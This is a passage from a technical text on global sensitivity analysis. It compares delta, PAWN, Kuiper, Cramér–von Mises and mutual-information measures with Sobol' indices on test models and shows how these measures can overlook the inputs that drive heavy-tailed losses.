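| 10 | 0.107 | 0.1 | 0.00008 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.2 |

For the earlier product, whose inputs have log-variances of 1, 1 and 4, the deltas are about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.40, so the first two inputs no longer look negligible.

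A drawback of invariance is that delta does not reflect the size of losses. If every loss above a billion euros became a thousand times larger, no delta would change, which is one reason the measure can be insensitive to the far tail.

### Earlier measures of the whole distribution

Delta was not the first measure to compare whole distributions. Borgonovo and colleagues credit Park and Ahn (1994) with the idea of measuring the shift between output densities. Park and Ahn used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

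∫ f(y) ln[f(y) / f(y | x)] dy.

This breaks down if fixing an input rules out some outputs, because the fraction then has a zero in the denominator. The Ishigami function from the previous section ranges from −10.7 to 17.7, but it is never negative when X₁ lies between 0 and π. For those values of X₁, the divergence is infinite, however small the probability of the excluded outputs. In delta, excluded outputs count in proportion to their probability.

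Chun, Han and Tak (2000) compared quantiles instead. Their measure starts from a base case, in which all inputs have their usual distributions, and a sensitivity case, in which the analyst changes one of them. The change may remove the input's uncertainty, alter its range or give it a different type of distribution. If q₀(α) and q₁(α) are the α-quantiles of the output in the two cases, the measure is

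CHT = √( ∫ [q₁(α) − q₀(α)]² dα ) / E[Y₀],

where the integral runs over α from 0 to 1 and E[Y₀] is the mean output in the base case. In words, it is the typical movement of a quantile as a fraction of the mean.

Borgonovo mainly objects that the result depends on the chosen sensitivity case. If the analyst fixes an input at one value, the measure describes only the effect of that value, although the input's true value is unknown. Delta averages over all the input's possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and does not require the analyst to assume a hypothetical change.

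Unlike delta, the Chun–Han–Tak measure depends on the size of extreme losses, because a quantile that moves by a billion euros counts far more than one that moves by a thousand. For the same reason, it is not invariant under a logarithm, and it can be infinite when the tail index is 2 or less.

### The Ishigami test

Borgonovo tested delta on a version of the Ishigami function with a coefficient of 5 in place of 7:

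Y = sin X₁ + 5 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁.

Borgonovo first ran the model 1,000 times and fitted a logistic density to the outputs. The next step was to fix X₁ at a randomly drawn value, 1.029, run the model again with the other inputs varying, and fit a beta density to the results. The area between the two curves was 0.638. A second value, 2.84, gave an area of 0.58. After 1,000 such values, the estimated delta of X₁ was 0.33. The number of model runs this method needs is the number of inputs times the number of fixed values times the number of runs at each, so it suits only fast models.

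The table shows the published results, with exact Sobol' indices in brackets:

| Input | Delta | First-order index | Total index | Chun–Han–Tak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.33 | 0.39 (0.40) | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.66 |
| X₂ | 0.39 | 0.29 (0.29) | 0.34 (0.29) | 0.98 |
| X₃ | 0.28 | 0.02 (0) | 0.28 (0.31) | 0.67 |

X₃ has a delta of 0.28 even though its first-order index is practically zero. The output lies between −1 and 6 when X₃ is 0, and between −10.7 and 15.7 when X₃ is π. The total index also reflects this difference, and its exact value is slightly higher for X₃ than for X₂.

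Delta ranks X₂ first, whereas both Sobol' indices rank X₁ first. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) explains a similar reversal between the total index and a measure based on entropy (the average negative logarithm of the density). In the Ishigami function, sin X₁ is multiplied by 1 + 0.1 X₃⁴, which grows from 1 to 10.7 as X₃ moves from 0 to the edge of its range. Variance depends on the square of this factor, which reaches 115, while entropy depends on its logarithm, which reaches only 2.4. Much of X₁'s importance for the variance therefore comes from values of X₃ near the edges of its range, and that importance drops sharply if the range is narrowed by 10%.

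The same explanation probably applies to delta, which is not an entropy measure but also limits how much any set of outputs can contribute. For someone concerned with the highest outputs, the variance ranking is the better choice here, since those outputs depend mainly on X₁ and X₃.

### The fault-tree test

Borgonovo's second test uses a fault tree from Iman (1987). The probability of the top event is a sum of ten products, each of three inputs:

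Y = X₁X₃X₅ + X₁X₃X₆ + X₁X₄X₅ + X₁X₄X₆ + X₂X₃X₄ + X₂X₃X₅ + X₂X₄X₅ + X₂X₅X₆ + X₂X₄X₇ + X₂X₆X₇.

X₁ and X₂ have means of 2 and 3, and the means of X₃ to X₇ are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.005 and 0.003. All seven inputs are lognormal with an error factor of 2, so each 95% quantile is twice the median.

Delta ranks X₆ first, then X₅ and X₂, while the total index ranks X₂ first, then X₆ and X₅. The Chun–Han–Tak measure gives the same ranking as the first-order index, with X₂ first. All four measures rank X₃ last. Borgonovo concludes that X₂ matters most to the variance and X₆ to the whole distribution.

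There is reason to doubt this conclusion. All the inputs have the same relative spread, so the input whose percentage changes move the output most should also shift its distribution most. The products containing X₂ supply 75% of the mean output, and those containing X₆ supply 62%. A 1% rise in X₂ thus raises the output by about 0.75%, against 0.62% for X₆. Treating the logarithm of the output as a sum of normal terms with these weights gives approximate deltas, shown here beside the published ones and the exact total indices:

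| Input | Published delta | Approximate delta | Exact total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| X₂ | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| X₃ | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| X₄ | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| X₅ | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| X₆ | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| X₇ | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The approximate deltas rank the inputs in almost the same order as the total index, with X₂ clearly first. The published reversal is probably an estimation error, perhaps from fitting curves to limited samples.

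Borgonovo then raised every error factor from 2 to 6. The sum of the first-order indices fell from 94% to 57%, while the sum of the deltas fell only from 99% to 86%. With the stated distributions, the exact first-order sums are 91% and 37%, so the real contrast is greater. Wider distributions shift variance from individual inputs to interactions because the products contribute more to it. Delta is much less affected because it gives the same result on the log scale, where products become sums. The approximate deltas already sum to 86% at an error factor of 2, so the small published decline may not be real.

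A ten-input model of metal strength provides better evidence that the rankings can differ. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) found that input 6 alone explains about 70% of the variance, input 3 about 10% and input 7 about 5%. Delta also ranks input 6 first, but puts input 7 ahead of input 3. Inputs 4 and 8 are unimportant by both measures. Francom and Nachtsheim checked their estimates of delta against a calculation with ten million runs.

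### Why deltas are not shares

Borgonovo found that the deltas added up to about 1 in both tests, and took this as a sign that the inputs' effects are separable, meaning that the delta of a group equals the sum of its members' deltas. A delta of 0.20 still can't be read as a fifth of the uncertainty, because deltas don't always add up to 1, even when the inputs don't interact. In a sum of equal normal inputs, for example, they add up to 0.61 with two inputs and 3.2 with a hundred.

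Distances between densities generally do not add up the way variances of independent terms do. With two equal normal inputs, learning either X₁ or X₂ alone shifts the output density by 0.31 on average. Learning X₂ after X₁ determines the output exactly, which shifts the density by a further 1. The joint delta is 1, not 1.31, because it measures the distance directly from the original density to the final one, which can be less than the sum of the two steps.

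With many inputs, the deltas add up to more than 1 because delta grows roughly with the square root of an input's share of the variance. For a small share S in a sum of normal inputs, delta is about √S/π, so an input with 1% of the variance has a delta of 0.032 and one with 0.01% has a delta of 0.003. The square root also makes inputs look more alike by delta than by variance share. Variance shares of 70%, 10% and 5%, like those in the metal model, would correspond to deltas of about 0.43, 0.11 and 0.07 in a sum of normal inputs.

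Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, notes that one can define an interaction by subtracting the deltas of two inputs from the delta of the pair, but nothing guarantees that the remainder measures interaction alone. Da Veiga also notes that delta has no natural total to divide by, as there is with variance. Derennes and colleagues suggest combining delta with Shapley effects, a method from game theory that divides a joint result among its contributors. This would produce shares that add up, but it would require calculating deltas for many groups of inputs.

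### What a value of delta means

Francom and Nachtsheim consider delta powerful but less interpretable than a Sobol' index. An average area between densities is less familiar than a statement such as "this input explains 30% of the variance." They also note that delta does not show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, although plots of the conditional densities can.

Delta is an average total variation distance, so a delta of 0.3 means that learning the input changes the probability of some event by 30 percentage points on average. Delta can also be understood through a guessing game. A player sees one output and must say whether it came from the unconditional or the conditional distribution, each being equally likely. Without seeing the output, the player would be right half of the time. With a delta of 0.3, the best strategy is right 65% of the time on average.

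In a sum of normal inputs, a delta of 0.1 corresponds to about 9% of the variance, 0.2 to about 28% and 0.3 to just under half. These equivalents also help to judge whether a delta is large, provided that the output has no point mass.

The event whose probability changes most may still be of no interest to anyone. It can differ from one value of the input to the next, and it is often a range of ordinary outcomes. When the levee's capacity turns out to be 12, the event is that no loss occurs. The levee's owner would want to know that the probability of a loss has fallen to about an eighth of its former value, but the distance of 0.13 does not show this.

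## PAWN and other distances between output distributions

Delta measures the largest change in the probability of any event when an input becomes known. PAWN considers only events of the form "the loss is at most y", whose probabilities are the values of the cumulative distribution function. Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener proposed PAWN, named from letters in their surnames, in the 2015 paper *A simple and efficient method for global sensitivity analysis based on cumulative distribution functions*. Researchers soon adopted it, especially in environmental science. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, counted 94 citations by September 2019.

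### The largest gap between two curves

Suppose an analyst learns that an input Xᵢ has the value x. The largest vertical gap between the unconditional and conditional cumulative curves is

KS(x) = max over y of |F(y) − F(y | Xᵢ = x)|.

KS(x) is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which statisticians also use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The PAWN index is the mean, median or maximum of KS(x) over the possible values of the input. Like delta, it lies between 0 and 1 and is invariant under increasing transformations of the output.

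In the levee model, when the capacity is 12, the gap between the curves is widest at a loss of zero, so KS is 0.13, the same as the total variation distance. In the investment model, where Y = V × Z, the probability that the loss is at most 2.16 is 78% overall and 98% in a calm market, so KS is 0.20, half the total variation distance of 0.40. A calm market makes both large losses and large gains less likely, but the gap at any one point measures only one of these changes.

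The choice of summary matters most when an input's influential values are rare. If the market is turbulent only once in a thousand draws, KS is 0.0004 for the calm state and 0.40 for the turbulent one. The mean is 0.0008, the median 0.0004 and the maximum 0.40. An analyst would notice V only from the maximum, but the maximum depends on a single value of the input and is therefore the most sensitive to sampling error.

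### Computing PAWN from existing runs

Pianosi and Wagener preferred cumulative curves to densities because they are easier to estimate. The estimate of F(y) is the fraction of runs with an output of at most y. To estimate a density, an analyst must decide how much to smooth the data, and no single amount works well when outputs span several orders of magnitude.

The original procedure held each input at a series of fixed values and ran the model many times at each. In 2018 Pianosi and Wagener published a version that works from an existing sample. The analyst sorts the sample by the input and cuts it into n intervals with about equal numbers of runs. The outputs in each interval approximate a conditional sample, and the unconditional sample is either the whole sample or a random part of it. The same N runs can be used for every input. Pianosi and Wagener suggest starting with 10 intervals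 and then trying a few more and a few fewer.

Even an input with no influence gets a positive score, because two finite samples from the same distribution almost never have identical curves. If the analyst cuts the unconditional sample to the size of one interval, such an input scores about 0.06 on average with 2,000 runs in 5 intervals, and 0.34 with 200 runs in 20 intervals, where each curve is based on only 10 runs.

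The 2018 method therefore includes a dummy input, whose score comes from repeatedly resampling the unconditional outputs. An input counts as influential only if it scores clearly higher than the dummy. *An evaluation of empirical equations for assessing local scour around bridge piers* (2026), a study of erosion around bridge foundations, uses this dummy with the mean gap and resampled error ranges.

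Analysts can also compute PAWN and Sobol' indices from the same runs, as *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (2026) does for a model of floods and loan defaults. One reason it gives for adding PAWN is that the index responds to changes in the tails that leave the variance unchanged. This is true in principle, but a change confined to the far tail produces only a small gap between the cumulative distribution functions.

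### Restricting the gap to extreme outputs

The website of the SAFE Toolbox, the software that implements PAWN, lists as an advantage that users can focus the index on part of the output range, such as extreme values. To do this, the analyst looks for the largest gap only among outputs above a threshold t:

KS(x; t) = max over y ≥ t of |F(y) − F(y | Xᵢ = x)|.

In the investment model with equally likely markets, restricting the range to losses above 20 has this effect:

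| Range and summary | V (market state) | Z (standard normal) |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs, mean | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Losses above 20, mean | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Losses above 20, median | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Losses above 20, maximum | 0.011 | about 0.5 |

The probability of a loss above 20 is 1.1% overall, zero in a calm market and 2.3% in a turbulent one, so the gap for V is 1.1 percentage points in either state. Most values of Z rule out such a loss, so their gap is also 1.1 points. A value of Z above 2 raises the probability to about 50%, a gap of about 49 points. The mean gap is therefore twice as large for Z as for V, the median gap is the same for both, and the maximum gap is more than 40 times as large for Z. Anyone who reports a restricted index needs to state which summary it uses. The scores are also small by construction, which limits how well they can reveal the causes of rare losses.

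### A skewed ratio

Pianosi and Wagener supported their case for PAWN with a test function from Liu, Chen and Sudjianto (2006):

Y = X₁ / X₂,

where X₁ and X₂ have chi-squared distributions (the distribution of a sum of squared standard normals) with 10 and 13.978 degrees of freedom. The output is skewed, and because very small denominators produce very large ratios, it has a power-law tail with an index of about 7. The total Sobol' index of both inputs is 0.546.

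Liu and colleagues had ranked X₁ first using relative entropy, and PAWN gives the same ranking. Pianosi and Wagener took this agreement as evidence that PAWN discriminates better than Sobol' indices. The logarithm of X₁ has a variance of 0.22 and that of X₂ 0.15, so learning X₁ shifts the bulk of the distribution more. Treating both logarithms as normal gives a mean gap of about 0.33 for X₁ and 0.25 for X₂.

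For extreme ratios, however, X₂ matters far more. The ratio exceeds 4.6 about once in 1,000 draws. Fixing X₁ at its median lowers that probability to about 1 in 10,000, while fixing X₂ at its median lowers it to about 2 in a billion. The example shows that PAWN can distinguish between inputs that Sobol' indices cannot, but it ranks X₁ first even though X₁ has less effect on the tail.

### How much the design choices matter

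Puy and colleagues carried out what they call a sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis. They treated the choices behind a PAWN calculation as uncertain inputs and the resulting index as the output. They varied the number of runs from 200 to 2,000, the number of intervals from 5 to 20, the summary statistic (mean, median or maximum), and the random seed that determined which runs formed the unconditional sample. For comparison, they varied the number of runs and the estimation formula behind the total Sobol' index.

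They drew 8,192 base combinations of these choices and applied them to four functions with skewed outputs: the ratio above, a version of the Ishigami function, the Sobol' G function with 8 inputs, and the Morris function with 20. Each input thus received a distribution of scores. If the distributions of two inputs overlap, an analyst who makes unlucky choices may rank them in the wrong order. The table gives the overlap as a percentage of the area under each curve.

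| Inputs compared | PAWN, any summary | PAWN, mean or median | Total Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami: X₃ and the nearly inert X₂ | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Ratio: X₁ and X₂ | 29% | 13% | 55% |
| Sobol' G: X₁ and X₂ | 11% | 4% | about 0% |
| Sobol' G: X₂ and X₃ | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Morris: X₈–X₁₀ and inert inputs | 18–25% | 1–8% | 0–5% |

Puy and colleagues point out that the 55% for the ratio is not a failure of the Sobol' method, because the exact total indices are equal. PAWN does worse in the other rows. Dropping the maximum helps a lot. Among the remaining choices, the number of runs accounts for up to about 60% of the variance in the PAWN index and the number of intervals for about 20%. This is consistent with the scores of inert inputs above, which depend heavily on how many runs fall in each interval. The choices also interact, so varying them one at a time can make the index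 look more stable than it is.

PAWN performs worst on inputs X₁ to X₆ of the Morris function, which act almost entirely through interactions. Their PAWN scores overlap with those of inert inputs by 75–95%, and still by 35–90% in a favourable setting with 2,500 to 4,000 runs, 15 to 20 intervals and a summary statistic other than the maximum. With the total index, the overlap is at most 4%.

Part of this difference comes from what the two measures are designed to detect. PAWN and delta ask what an analyst learns from one input while the others remain unknown, and the total index does not. Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give an extreme example:

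Y = (X₁ + X₂) mod 1.

If both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the output is uniform whatever the value of X₁. PAWN and delta are therefore 0 for both inputs, although each input's total index is 1. More runs would not change this. The Morris result is good evidence against using PAWN to decide which inputs to fix at a constant, but weaker evidence that PAWN's estimates are poor.

The test functions also favour the Sobol' indices because three of the four have bounded outputs and the ratio has a tail index of about 7, so variances are always finite and fairly easy to estimate. The experiment does not cover losses with a tail index below 4, for which estimates of Sobol' indices are themselves erratic. Puy and colleagues do not recommend abandoning PAWN, and see a role for moment-independent measures when outputs have long tails.

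Pianosi and Wagener reviewed the manuscript. According to the SAFE Toolbox website, some of the manuscript's strong conclusions are "not completely supported by the experiments", and the authors ignored a further analysis included in the review. The website offers the review and its code.

A later test by Lo Piano and colleagues, who included all three critics, produced milder results. The sampling method most affected how accurately PAWN ranked the inputs, with a total index of 0.59, and the number of intervals also mattered. But PAWN missed almost no influential inputs, and the design choices had nearly additive effects. An analyst can therefore learn much about how stable a PAWN ranking is by repeating it with a different sample and a few different numbers of intervals.

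### An average distance between distributions

PAWN with the mean as its summary belongs to a large family. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke, in *A Common Rationale for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, write its members as

ξᵢ = E[d(P, P(· | Xᵢ))],

where P is the unconditional distribution of the output, P(· | Xᵢ) the conditional one, and d some measure of the difference between them. The analyst computes d for each value of the input and averages the results. With d equal to the squared change in the mean divided by the output variance, ξᵢ is the first-order Sobol' index. With half the area between the densities, it is delta, and with the largest gap between the cumulative curves, it is the mean version of PAWN. The median and maximum versions fall outside the family because they do not average over the input.

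The Kuiper distance adds the largest gap in each direction:

Kuiper(x) = max over y of [F(y | x) − F(y)] + max over y of [F(y) − F(y | x)].

This equals the largest change in the probability of any interval, such as a loss between 1 and 5 million. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance allows only intervals that extend indefinitely in one direction, and total variation allows any set of outcomes. Each distance takes its maximum over a wider class of events than the one before, so

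KS ≤ Kuiper ≤ total variation.

Averaging preserves the order, so mean PAWN cannot exceed delta. The Kuiper distance is at most twice the KS distance, because it is the sum of two gaps and the KS distance is the larger of them.

The gap between the mean KS distance and delta depends on how an input affects the output. Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke give exact values for a weighted sum of 21 correlated normal inputs, where learning an input mainly shifts the output up or down. For the seven most important inputs, the mean KS distance is 0.205 and delta is 0.212. For the others, the two measures differ by 0.001. When an input changes only the spread, as V does, KS captures half of the change.

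The Kuiper measure equals delta if the unconditional density crosses each conditional density at most twice, and an analyst can then obtain delta without estimating a density. Plischke and Borgonovo report that the equality holds whenever all these densities have a single peak, but two single-peaked densities can cross four times. For example, a Student t density is higher than a normal density with the same variance in the centre and in both tails. Because these are three separate intervals, the Kuiper distance between the two distributions is smaller than their total variation distance.

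### Cramér–von Mises and mutual information

The Cramér–von Mises index uses the gap between the cumulative curves at every output value, and not just where it is largest. Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance*, define it as

Cᵢ = ∫ E[(F(y | Xᵢ) − F(y))²] dF(y) / ∫ F(y)(1 − F(y)) dF(y).

The "dF(y)" means that each output value counts in proportion to its probability. For a continuous output, the denominator is 1/6.

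One can read Cᵢ as a combination of many Sobol' indices. For a threshold y, let the output be 1 if the loss is at most y and 0 otherwise. The expectation in the numerator is how much learning Xᵢ would reduce the variance of this output on average, and F(y)(1 − F(y)) is its total variance. The index averages both over thresholds drawn from the distribution of the loss. When the inputs are independent, the indices, including those for interactions, add up to 1, as Sobol' indices do but deltas do not. Gamboa and colleagues propose an estimator whose runs can also be used to compute the Sobol' indices.

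The index gives most weight to changes where outputs are common. Thresholds beyond the 99% quantile receive only 1% of the weight, and the squared gaps there are tiny. Gamboa and colleagues consider dividing by F(y)(1 − F(y)) before integrating, as in the Anderson–Darling test, which would give the tails more influence. They advise against it because the integral might not exist and estimates can blow up where the divisor approaches zero. For a single continuous output, the integral always exists because the quantity divided can never exceed the divisor. The estimates can still blow up, though, and the gain may be small. In the investment model, this change raises the index of V only from 0.094 to 0.099.

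Mutual information comes from information theory and uses the ratio of the densities:

Iᵢ = E[∫ f(y | Xᵢ) ln[f(y | Xᵢ) / f(y)] dy].

Mutual information, I, equals the average reduction in the output's entropy when the analyst learns Xᵢ, so it is larger for inputs that concentrate the output in a narrow range. It reverses the roles of the two densities in Park and Ahn's divergence, and therefore remains finite when an input merely rules out some outputs. But it is infinite when an input leaves only a few separate values possible. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (Chen and Li, 2024) quotes a normalised version, √(1 − e^(−2I)), which runs from 0 to 1. For a sum of normal inputs, this version equals the square root of the input's share of the variance. Mutual information also bounds delta, which can be at most √(I/2).

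The investment model with equally likely markets shows how much the measures can differ:

| Measure | V (market state) | Z (standard normal) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cramér–von Mises index | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| PAWN, mean | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Kuiper | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Delta | 0.40 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.43 | infinite |

Once Z is known, the output can only be Z or 10Z. Delta is then 1 and mutual information is infinite, although the analyst still does not know which of two very different losses will occur. Delta and the other moment-independent measures in the table do not reflect how far apart two losses are. Optimal-transport distances do, because they measure how far probability has to move.

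### A fire model in which the rankings disagree

Chen and Li compared four measures on a model of how fast fire spreads through dry Australian eucalypt forest. Its inputs are air temperature, relative humidity, wind speed and fuel age (the number of years over which burnable material has built up). At wind speeds up to 5 km/h, the spread rate depends only on humidity and temperature. Above 5 km/h, the model adds a term that grows with wind speed and fuel age.

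They gave wind speed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h and moved its mean from 2 to 8 km/h. All four measures gave the same ranking when the wind was almost certainly on one side of the threshold, but their rankings could differ in between. Wind overtook humidity at a mean of 4.2 km/h by the total Sobol' index, 4.6 by delta, 4.8 by mutual information and 4.9 by PAWN. At a mean of 4.7 km/h, the scores were as follows, with ranks in brackets:

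| Input | Total Sobol' index | Delta | Mutual information | PAWN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.92 (1) | 0.35 (1) | 0.61 (2) | 0.50 (2) |
| Humidity | 0.10 (2) | 0.19 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.61 (1) |
| Temperature | 0.01 (4) | 0.11 (3) | 0.03 (3) | 0.21 (3) |
| Fuel age | 0.02 (3) | 0.10 (4) | 0.01 (4) | 0.08 (4) |

Chen and Li attribute the Sobol' ranking to the output's long upper tail, which comes from the runs with wind above the threshold. Because the model's inputs are bounded, this tail is not heavy in the strict sense, although Chen and Li describe it that way. Fixing the wind at 4.7 km/h removes the tail and cuts the output variance from 246 to 20, whereas fixing humidity at its mean leaves a variance of 220. They say delta and mutual information disagree because delta responds to changes in the range of outputs, while mutual information responds to how tightly the outputs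 cluster.

But the published scores are inconsistent with one another. Mean PAWN can't exceed delta if both average over the input in the same way, yet it does for three of the four inputs. For humidity, mean PAWN is 0.61 and delta is 0.19.

An approximate calculation suggests that the published delta for humidity is much too low. The wind stays below the threshold in 73% of runs. Within those runs, humidity accounts for about 92% of the variance, which corresponds to a delta of about 0.65, so its delta over all runs should be roughly 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.35 for wind, which matches the published value. The likely cause of the low humidity value is the smoothing used to estimate the densities. Common rules set the smoothing width in proportion to the standard deviation, which the long tail raises to 15.7 metres per hour. Most outputs lie in a cluster with a standard deviation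 of only 4.4, so a width based on the larger figure would blur the changes that humidity causes within the cluster.

The PAWN scores for wind and humidity look too high, perhaps because the calculation weighted equal-width intervals equally, even those containing few runs. If both errors were corrected, delta, PAWN and mutual information would probably all rank humidity first, and only the Sobol' index would rank wind above humidity.

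The Sobol' ranking is the most useful of the four for someone planning an evacuation, although Chen and Li call it "radical" and suggest that analysts may not want to base decisions on it in such cases. Within the ranges allowed for humidity and temperature, the fire cannot spread faster than 76 metres per hour unless the wind exceeds 5 km/h, so wind determines whether the fastest fires can happen. Fuel age, which only the Sobol' index ranks above temperature, affects how fast those fires spread.

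## Why whole-distribution measures can still overlook the tail

Delta and the mean version of PAWN weight each part of the output distribution by its probability, so a rare part adds little to the score, however large its losses. Reviews and software guides still often recommend moment-independent measures for heavy-tailed outputs. Kozlova and Yeomans, for example, call them "better suited" to outputs that are skewed, heavy-tailed or have several peaks, and the SAFE Toolbox website suggests PAWN when the output is highly skewed. Variance does describe such outputs poorly, and the recommendation works when the same inputs drive ordinary and extreme losses, but it can fail badly when different inputs drive the extreme losses.

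### How much the tail can add to delta

Delta is half the average area between the unconditional and conditional densities. Consider only the part of that area above a threshold t. The gap between two densities is never larger than their sum. Above t, the area under the unconditional density is P(Y > t), and the area under the conditional density is P(Y > t | Xᵢ), which also averages P(Y > t). Therefore

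½ E[∫ₜ^∞ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy] ≤ ½ [P(Y > t) + P(Y > t)] = P(Y > t).

Losses beyond the 99.9% quantile can add at most 0.001 to any input's delta. For a lognormal loss with σ = 3, those losses make up 46% of the expected loss.

An input that acts only on the tail can score up to twice this limit, because changing the probability of extreme losses also changes the probability of ordinary ones. Suppose one system in 1,000 has a hidden defect that causes a catastrophe, and nothing else can cause one. Learning that a system has the defect shifts the distribution by 0.999, while learning that it doesn't, as happens for the other 999 systems, shifts it by 0.001. Delta, the average shift, is then 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, even though the defect explains every catastrophe.

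Dell’Oca, Guadagnini and Riva (2020), in *Copula density-driven Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that a single index cannot show whether an input matters more at low or high outputs. They calculate a separate index for each output value y:

I(y) = ½ E|c(U, F(y)) − 1|,

where c is the copula density and U the rank of the input. I(y) is the total variation distance between the input's usual distribution and its distribution among runs that end at y. It is close to 1 if seeing the output y would reveal a lot about the input. Delta is the average of I(y) over all quantiles of the output, so the worst 0.1% of outputs get 0.1% of the weight.

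This averaging hides the tail driver in the earlier sum of a normal term X₁, with a standard deviation of 10, and a small heavy-tailed term X₂:

| | X₁ (normal) | X₂ (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| I at an output of 100 | 0.16 | nearly 1 |
| Delta | 0.91 | 0.018 |

Most of X₂'s delta comes from its ordinary values, and values above 10 contribute less than 0.0005 of it. If X₂ were exponential with the same mean, its delta would barely change, to 0.015, but the probability of an output above 100 would fall from one in a million to about 10⁻²³. Delta therefore differs little between a term that causes nearly all extreme losses and one that causes practically none.

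The mean PAWN index of X₂ is also about 0.018, well below the roughly 0.06 that an inert input would get by chance with 2,000 runs split into 5 intervals. An analyst using PAWN's dummy test would therefore probably discard X₂.

### Restricted PAWN needs rescaling

Restricting PAWN to outputs above t removes the influence of ordinary losses, but the gaps it measures are still small on average when such outputs are rare. Above t, the gap between the cumulative curves is the difference between two exceedance probabilities, one at most P(Y > t) and the other at most P(Y > t | Xᵢ). The gap is therefore at most the sum of these two bounds, and its average over Xᵢ is at most 2P(Y > t).

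In the investment model, losses above 20 have a probability of 1.14%, so the mean restricted index can be at most 0.023. The index is 0.011 for the market state V and 0.022 for the normal factor Z. Dividing these values by the maximum gives 0.50 and 0.98, which are easier to interpret but no more precise, since 2,000 runs contain only about 23 losses above 20.

A newer diagnostic has a similar limit. *Beyond Global Importance* (Kozlova, Helo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index, H, of how much the importance of inputs varies across a model. The runs are divided into regions of equal size, for instance by output, and each input's share of importance is calculated in each region. H is the average total variation distance between the shares in every pair of regions. For example, if two inputs have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one of two regions and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, H is 0.6.

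The method uses five regions by default, so the top one contains the worst 20% of outcomes and can hide a change in the worst 0.1%. With 1,000 regions, the worst 0.1% would have its own region, but only 0.2% of the pairs would include it, so a difference confined to that region could raise H by at most 0.002. The analyst can also define the regions, and splitting the runs into two at a threshold gives the tail full weight because the only pair includes it.

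### A parallel result for forecasts

Forecasters face the same difficulty. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast distribution once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that proper scoring rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour.

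Their argument starts with a true distribution G and replaces a small fraction λ of it with a heavier-tailed distribution F. However small λ is, the mixture has the tail index of F. But the extra expected penalty for forecasting the mixture instead of G is at most

λ/(1 − λ) × K,

where K is the extra penalty for forecasting G when F is true. As λ shrinks, this goes to zero. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of neural networks that predict from tables of data, repeats the warning that forecasts with similar scores can have different tails.

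The total variation distance between G and the mixture is at most λ. If G is exponential and one part in a million comes from a power law with a tail index of 0.8, the expected loss becomes infinite, but the distance is still at most 0.000001. This bound is stricter than the one for scoring rules because it holds for any F. Under a squared-error rule, K grows with the losses in F. If losses in F average a billion euros more than those in G, a one-in-a-million share raises the mean by 1,000 euros, which a measure based on the mean can detect.

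### The price of transformation invariance

If every loss beyond the 99% quantile became 1,000 times larger, delta, PAWN, the Kuiper measure, the Cramér–von Mises index and mutual information would all stay the same. For a lognormal loss with σ = 2, the expected loss would rise about 370-fold.

*The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) proves invariance for all measures based on f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between two densities. Delta and mutual information both belong to this family, so switching between them does not make the results reflect the size of losses.

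In the earlier example of a firm with a 1% chance of a billion-euro catastrophe, delta is 0.50 for the routine loss and 0.02 for the catastrophe. These values would be the same if the catastrophe cost €2 million or €1 trillion, although it would account for 4% of the expected loss at €2 million and over 99.99% at €1 trillion.

*Invariant Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* presents invariance as an advantage for investors because the ranking does not depend on the investor's utility function, which describes how much each outcome is worth to them. This helps an analyst who does not know the client's attitude to risk. But a firm that would go bankrupt from a billion-euro loss gets the same ranking as one that could easily absorb it.

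### A reversal in a two-factor model

Let P = p₁ × p₂ be the probability of a catastrophe, where p₁ is the probability that a hazard arises and p₂ is the probability that the safeguards then fail. The analyst gives p₁ a 10% chance of being 0.5 and a 90% chance of being 0.0005, and considers p₂ equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6.

P is then 0.0002 or 0.0003, with a 45% chance of each, or 0.2 or 0.3, with a 5% chance of each. Its mean is 0.025, and more than 99% of that comes from the branch where p₁ is 0.5. Learning p₁ would change the estimate to either 0.25 or 0.00025, while learning p₂ would change it only to 0.020 or 0.030. Yet most moment-independent measures rank p₂ first:

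| Measure | p₁ (hazard) | p₂ (safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.996 | 0.04 |
| Delta | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| PAWN, mean | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| PAWN, median | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| PAWN, maximum | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Cramér–von Mises index | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Mutual information | 0.33 | 0.69 |

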